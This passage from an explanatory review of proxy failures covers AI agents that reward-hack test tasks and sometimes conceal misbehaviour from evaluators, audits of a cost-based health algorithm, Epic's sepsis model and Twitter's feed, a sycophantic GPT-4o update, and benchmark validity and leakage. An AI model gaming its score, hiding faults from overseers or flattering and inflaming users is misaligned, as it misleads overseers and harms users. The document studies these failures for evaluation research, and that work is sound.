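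In ten-game sessions of Wordle, agents that had hacked once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues take this as a sign of deliberate exploitation, but any agent that remembers a method that worked would be likely to repeat it. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of hacks by models whose reasoning was visible, and the models often presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort. This shows that the choice was often not accidental, though a model's written justification may not be the real cause of its behavior.

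Gui takes a middle position, calling the behaviour a "learned shortcut" from training environments where the answer was available. The models still searched in an environment that contained no answer, which supports this. But Gui examined only finished models, and an agent without this habit might also search before discovering that there was no answer to find.

On present evidence, agents seem more likely to have learned a tendency that depends heavily on the situation than a single fixed goal. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as requiring that the system could readily have done the intended task, so impossible tasks can't demonstrate it and very hard ones are doubtful cases. A better test would use tasks that the agent reliably completes when no shortcut exists, state clearly which shortcuts are off limits, and vary whether taking one improves the score. An agent that pursues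 the score should stop taking the shortcut when it no longer improves the score, while one that has learned a habit may continue.

Falling rates in future models would also be hard to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that these faults were easy to see. It says a model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection.

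## Audits of systems in everyday use

Most of the failures described so far happened in settings that researchers designed. An audit examines a system that people already use. The auditor identifies the proxy that the system's developers chose, finds a separate measure of the intended goal, and compares the two on real cases. Outside researchers have done this in detail for two algorithms in US hospitals and for Twitter's feed. OpenAI has also published an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong.

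### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used.

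The goal was to reach the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm's target variable was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims without using race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

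The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm worked as a predictor of cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. To check the scores against need, the researchers counted the active chronic conditions in each patient's records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

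An algorithm can predict cost accurately and still underestimate Black patients' need for care, because less is spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a White patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will then give the same score, $12,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so improving the cost predictions would not have closed the gap in scores. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, including transport, work, child care, mistrust and discrimination.

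The researchers then trained three models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target variable. They compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Target variable | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
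| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have missed how much the choice of target mattered, because each model was reasonably good at predicting the other two outcomes. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) similarly compared two simple models that differed only in their target, using data from the same study. The choice of target accounted for a gap of 0.47 conditions, which is large when the average patient had 1.35.

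Doctors had other information about their patients and could have used it to correct the algorithm's choices, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have made it 26.9%.

There was some reason to predict cost, because the programme was partly meant to save money. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) found that another algorithm could reduce the racial disparity without becoming less accurate at predicting health, but its test did not support the same conclusion for predicting cost. However, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other kinds of spending. Avoidable cost would therefore arguably have been a better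 target even for a developer who cared only about savings.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. People who struggle to see a doctor may have undiagnosed ones. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than the researchers measured.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. In these data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and the paper reports only the intention to build such changes into a later version. On the day the paper appeared, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its Impact Pro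 algorithm. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the letter, in which they called on the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records company, released a model that gives each hospital patient a frequently updated sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The goal was to alert staff to sepsis so that they could start treatment sooner.

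Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, 7% of all sepsis cases.

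The two AUCs differ partly because they use different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argued that Epic had built its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

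Epic objected that the study had used a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have reduced alerts but could not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The study's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

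Their paper examined the timing problem directly, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order can raise the patient's score without giving the doctor any new information. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran and colleagues measured the model's performance with three different cut-off times:

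| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For most patients, the model was therefore useful only if it predicted sepsis before clinicians acted, and its AUC for doing so was slightly worse than random guessing.

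That last figure may slightly understate the model's performance. The model had less information early in a stay. The researchers also used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while many without it spent days in hospital and so had more chances to get a high score. Even so, a model that catches 20% of cases before staff act is much less useful than an AUC of 0.87 suggests.

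Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own data, and addresses several criticisms of the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, while the old version ran silently on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time an outside test broadly confirmed the developer's claim. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers measured it against the time clinicians first recognised sepsis.

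The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours. The AUC was also lower when every score counted separately than when each patient counted once, at 0.72 to 0.83 for sepsis at any later point in the stay. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

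The researchers left out of the comparison patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, because the new version is unreliable during that time if no blood count is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study was also not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

The results still depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters. Its performance varied substantially among three standard definitions and was highest under Sepsis-3, the one that Wong, Currey and colleagues used. The comparison between Epic's two versions is still fair because both were tested against the same definition, but the new version might score lower under another one. As the researchers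 applied it, Sepsis-3 also requires clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis went untreated are counted as not having it.

External tests put the first version's AUC anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but it stayed in use after the published criticism. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version.

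### What Twitter's feed amplified

Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in its main feed by predicted engagement. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. If the intended goal was to show people what they wanted to see, Twitter was treating engagement with a tweet as a sign of wanting to see it. The company also benefited when people stayed longer, so engagement may have been closer to its own goal than to its users'.

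Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed with 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Everyone rated both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable findings.

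The differences are in standard deviations, where by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets), were more partisan (0.24) and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

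Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like those they were shown. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher (by 0.06) than the tweets in the chronological feed, but they rated its political choices 0.18 lower than that feed's political tweets. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted in general and a misleading one for politics. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent could easily have concluded that users preferred the algorithmic feed.

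One remedy is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly without people seeing more of their own side. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, at least if the goal includes healthy public debate.

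The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and 20 tweets is a tiny pool compared with what the platform can choose from. The chronological feed was not a neutral baseline, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. The results are stronger evidence of a mismatch with users' wishes than of lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months.

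The audit covers the feed at only one point in time. The researchers made their data and code available, which would help anyone repeat the comparison on the current feed.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks.

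OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

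An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users' clicks, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have 10%, the frank answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the frank answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

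OpenAI tested the update offline on a range of measures, including mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. No test in its release process specifically tracked sycophancy. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial therefore relied partly on the signal the model had just been trained to raise, so a good result was weak evidence that the signal was sound. A brief trial may also miss effects that build up over time. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

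Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain updates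 early.

OpenAI's account of its own mistake is unusually frank, but it includes no measurements of how sycophantic the model became. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and does not describe an experiment that removed the new signal while keeping the other changes. The evidence that the tests failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the thumbs-up button contributed to the problem. The experiments on imperfect proxies described earlier make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they can't confirm it.

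### Why known failures give no failure rate

These cases show that bad proxies can affect very large numbers of people, including in products that their developers had tested. Auditors do not choose systems at random, however, so the cases do not show what share of deployed systems have similar faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems have a seriously flawed proxy, and auditors, guided by complaints, examine half of those but only 2% of the others. They will find serious flaws in 25 of the 44 systems they audit, or 57%, although the true rate is 5%. Journals and newspapers may widen the gap if they are less likely to publish audits that find nothing wrong.

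Selection can also hide failures, because an audit needs a second measure of the goal and often access to a company's system. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as a rare opportunity, since companies usually keep large-scale algorithms private and outsiders have to guess how they work. They had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, its target variable and the patients' later health. Where nobody records what happens to people after a decision, a bad proxy could go unnoticed for years. The known cases could therefore make failure look either more or less common than it is.

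Examining every major product would avoid some of this bias, but only if the examiners chose a suitable measure. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms for predicting health risk, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues later audited. It judged accuracy by how well the algorithms predicted costs, so covering more of them could not have revealed that cost was the wrong target.

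*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a systematic review, covers 84 studies and 235 models that predict which sepsis patients will die. The externally tested models that the reviewers could combine had an average AUC of 0.79. But most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and few of the models had been rigorously tested externally. The review is a better guide to the state of this research than a handful of famous failures, but a published model may never be used in a hospital. An average AUC also doesn't show how many models would fail in use, or whether predicting death would help staff prevent it.

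The 2026 test of Epic's new model comes closer to meeting the requirements for estimating a failure rate, because it covered consecutive periods at four health systems, included successes as well as failures, and used the same main definition throughout. However, all four systems were large, had staff who took part in the research, and had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand. Hospitals with fewer resources might get worse results. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

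Epic evidently knows how many organisations use each version of its sepsis model, so researchers could ask the company for a full list and select hospitals at random. They would need to decide in advance how to define sepsis, which predictions to count and what result would count as failure. This would give a failure rate for one product. Estimating a rate for machine learning in general would require a similar list of deployed systems across many industries and a separate measure of success for each system.

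## Reviews and statistical checks of benchmarks

Auditors could fault the hospital algorithms because they had a second measure of the goal, such as how ill the patients were. Language-model benchmarks rarely have a second measure. Researchers can still learn a lot about a benchmark by reading how its makers justify it and checking whether similar benchmarks rank models in a similar order, but neither check can show that a high score predicts success in real work.

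### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut the list to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers, nine were relevant, and the model had wrongly rejected one of them.

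One reviewer coded each paper, answering set questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims. A second reviewer independently coded a random 46 papers, which gives some idea of how dependable the answers are:

| Finding | Share | Share of what | How often two reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | All papers | 54% |
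| Definition was contested | 47.8% | Papers that gave a definition | 49% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | All papers | 54% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% | All papers | 61% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | All papers | Not reported |

A concept is "contested" if it has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". The 47.8% excludes papers that gave no definition, so it amounts to about 37% of all papers. The appendix counts also include papers that gave no definition, and in those counts contested concepts outnumber agreed ones by 225 to 203.

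Agreement between reviewers was low. They agreed on whether a paper defined its concept for 54% of papers, less than the roughly 66% expected if each had answered "yes" at random 78% of the time. Across all 30 questions, average agreement was 68%, or 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. The overall shares could still be about right if the reviewers' errors cancel out, but it is safer to read 53.4% as "roughly half".

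That figure also counts papers that offered any evidence of validity, however weak. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the appendix shows that most of these were counted because the reviewer judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 papers made an actual comparison.

Some of the faults could easily mislead a user. About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how the model handles larger numbers.

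They also assess GSM8K, a widely used set of maths problems, and consider it a generally valid test of school maths. Its makers defined the task clearly and wrote new questions for it. Treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is more questionable, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it may miss influential benchmarks that companies released themselves. It also weights all benchmarks equally, so one that nobody uses counts as much as GSM8K. Its percentages describe how researchers write up new benchmarks. They don't show what share of benchmarks are invalid, because a paper can fail to define what its benchmark measures and still contain a good test.

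### Turning validity into correlations

Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity without relying on what a benchmark's makers wrote. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured and grouped similar descriptions, which gave four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, including bias and refusal of harmful requests.

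They compared rankings rather than scores, because 70% on one test may be harder to achieve than 90% on another. Suppose five models take five tests and finish in these places:

| Model | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Knowledge | Bias 1 | Bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

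The Spearman correlation summarises how well two columns match. If *d* is the difference between a model's places on the two tests and *n* is the number of models, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The two reasoning tests disagree by one place on four models, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which is good convergence. But the knowledge test has a correlation of 0.9 with each reasoning test, so these tests don't separate reasoning from knowledge. Bias 1 ranks the models much as a reasoning test would, since its correlation averages 0.75 with the reasoning tests and is only 0.2 with the other bias test.

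Before making their main comparison, Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model followed the required answer format. One of these four told models to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. 47 models got all 52 wrong.

### Safety tests disagree and capability tests overlap

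Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, tests of the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. The average correlation was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety concepts. This gap was 0.21 among the 27 older models and 0.38 among the 26 released from October 2024 onwards, so weak older models don't explain it.

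The capability tests had the opposite problem. With summarisation excluded, the average correlation between tests of different capabilities was the same, to two decimal places, as between tests of the same capability. A model's high rank on a reasoning benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicts its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

Desai and colleagues also checked answers to individual questions, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives a system of ability θ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty *b* correctly:

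1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

For each pair of benchmarks, the study compared a statistical model with one shared ability against one with a separate ability for each benchmark, and measured how much better the second predicted held-out answers. The average gain in AUC was 0.012 for tests of the same capability and 0.032 for tests of the same safety concept. It was 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, so a single ability described such a pair about as well as it described two tests of the same capability.

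The set-up may have exaggerated this overlap. To save computation, the researchers initially limited most multiple-choice answers to five tokens (short pieces of text) and told models to reply with only a letter. Models that normally write out their reasoning could not do so, which may have made some reasoning tests more like tests of recall.

The tests did clearly distinguish one pair of safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal. Models score well on refusal tests by declining harmful requests, and on over-refusal tests by answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The average correlation between the two kinds of test was −0.42, because cautious models tend to refuse both kinds of request. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch a fault that refusal tests could not, so they intended the two to measure different things.

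### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a well-known test of social bias. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased one that reasons badly.

The bias benchmark BBQ produces both an accuracy score and a separate bias score, and developers usually report accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score's average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The difference is modest, but it appeared in both older and newer models, and an earlier factor analysis had given a similar result. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the developers' release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A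 higher accuracy score could mean that a new model is less biased, or only that it reads questions more carefully.

Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more closely related to knowledge than to bias. Models use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they score worse the more their predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore look less fair. To check their method, the researchers applied it to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, whose scores were clearly more closely related to over-refusal than to any of the three capabilities they tried.

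Benchmark scores depended on the form of the test as well as its subject. The correlation between gender-bias and racial-bias scores from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether another language model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept being tested. Changing the default grading model barely affected this result.

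### One general ability, or just larger models

The overlap among capability tests may reflect general ability rather than a fault in the tests. A model that is good at most things will do well on tests of reasoning and of knowledge, even if both tests are valid. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't remove the effect of any such ability.

Researchers can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called latent factors, that explain many scores, much as a school might infer mathematical ability from marks in algebra and geometry. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, applied it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns also worked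 on the review of 445 benchmarks.

The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted a factor like this as general ability. Kearns argues that it is mainly a proxy for size, because models with more parameters (adjustable weights) tended to score higher on it. His alternative builds size in:

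ability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + error.

It also lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level expected from guessing. In this version, three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and multi-step reasoning.

He therefore interprets the overlap differently from Desai and colleagues, who take it as a sign that the tests may not measure separable capabilities. He thinks that separate capabilities exist and that size obscures them, but his own results support this only weakly. When he used the S-shaped curve without including size, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the inclusion of size, apparently split up the dominant factor. Including size improved the measures that penalise complexity but slightly worsened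 the others. His model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

Larger size could also cause general ability, and if it does, adjusting for size removes part of what the tests were meant to detect. Even after Kearns made that adjustment, the average correlation was 0.48, so the tasks have more in common than parameter counts can explain. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the tasks' shared format, since all 19 were multiple-choice.

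Correlations between benchmark scores also depend on which models are tested. Among children aged two to sixteen, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, the open models that Desai and colleagues used range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide can make almost any two capabilities correlate, even if they are distinct. Comparing models of similar overall strength would better test whether reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different things. An even better test would be to train a model in a way that should improve only reasoning or only knowledge, and see which scores rise.

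So if scores reflect general ability, these benchmarks do measure something, but they may not measure the specific skills they are named after. A law firm that picks the model with the best reasoning score will probably get a strong model, but it can't infer that the model is especially good at reasoning.

### Tests that disagree for good reasons

Low correlations among safety tests can also occur when the tests are sound. The Apgar score, for example, rates a newborn's health by adding up five signs. Desai and colleagues point out that these signs need not correlate with one another for the total to be useful. "Bias" may be a similar concept, in which case two tests could each measure a different part of it well.

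The bias tests in their study partly support this. Most penalise a model for treating groups differently, but one rewards it for doing so when the context makes that appropriate. A model that always ignores group membership could do well on most of the tests and badly on that one, and neither result would be wrong. So Desai and colleagues do not treat low agreement as proof that a safety test is badly made.

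The strong effect of test design is harder to explain this way. If the tests disagreed only because they covered different parts of bias, two tests of gender bias should have more in common than a gender score and a race score from one benchmark. Instead, the two scores from one benchmark had more in common. The researchers note that gender bias might itself have several parts, but repeatedly dividing the concept to explain disagreements would eventually produce a separate concept for every test.

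Whichever explanation is right, a developer can't substitute one of these tests for another. A good result on one bias benchmark supports a claim only about that kind of bias in that format. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which parts of a concept they cover and measure each part separately. Disagreements between tests would then be easier to interpret, because readers would know which tests should agree.

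### Test information that leaks into training

A well-designed test can still give an inflated score if there is leakage, meaning the model has had access to information it shouldn't have. Suppose a model gets 70% of new cases right, but 30% of the test cases were also in its training data and it has memorised them. Its measured accuracy will be 79%.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from fields where scientists use machine learning to support their findings. They found 22 papers reporting leakage, which together covered 17 fields and 294 affected studies. A running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies by May 2024. The rates vary widely between reviews:

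| Field | Studies reviewed | Studies with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 |
| Radiology (2022 review) | 50 | 39 |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |
| Neuroimaging (2021 review) | 122 | 18 |

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first, researchers fail to keep the test data separate, for example by using all the data to choose the model's inputs. In the second, the model gets an input that reveals the answer. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it, much as Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders. In the third, the test cases don't represent the people or situations that the claim is about. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

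Correcting leakage can overturn a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 political science papers on predicting civil war. Four claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and all four had leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

They describe their total of 648 as a lower bound, because most of the reviews looked only at the text of papers and not at the code. But the total is a count, not a rate, and it comes from fields where someone had looked for problems. It also includes cases of unrepresentative test data, which earlier writers on leakage had not counted. Errors can go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions an oncology paper in *Nature* that collected more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

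For language models, the main form of leakage is contamination, in which test questions or close variants appear in the training data. This can happen unintentionally, because many benchmarks are on the public internet, where developers get much of their training text. Bean and colleagues note that models' scores fell significantly when researchers replaced GSM8K with new questions of the same kind, and consider contamination the likely reason. Benchmark makers can keep some questions private or replace questions regularly, but neither helps if an agent can look up the answers during the test.

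Contamination is a particular problem when the leading models have similar scores, because a few leaked questions could change which model comes first. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that they barely distinguished between the best models. The rate was only somewhat lower for benchmarks less than two years old (42.9%) than for those more than five years old (54.5%).

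### What papers report and what users need

Chance can also change how models rank on a benchmark, since a one-point lead may be within the margin of error. Most researchers don't report the uncertainty that readers need to judge this.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers on language processing and computer vision, published from 2017 to 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 31 (16%) reported statistical significance and 26 (13%) gave error bars or something similar. None of the 73 papers from the main computer vision conference in the sample reported significance. Test data came from the same source as the training data in 175 papers (90%) and from elsewhere in 53 (27%), and some papers used both.

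Hutchinson and colleagues focused mainly on what such results leave out for someone deciding whether to use a model. That decision should depend on how the model will affect the people and systems around it, but they describe how evaluators simplify the question in steps. Evaluators first consider only the model's direct consequences, then only whether its predictions match the recorded answers, and then only a single average in which every error counts equally. A vision system therefore loses as much accuracy for overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement as for overlooking one crossing the road. Finally, evaluators assume that the test data resemble the data the model will receive in use.

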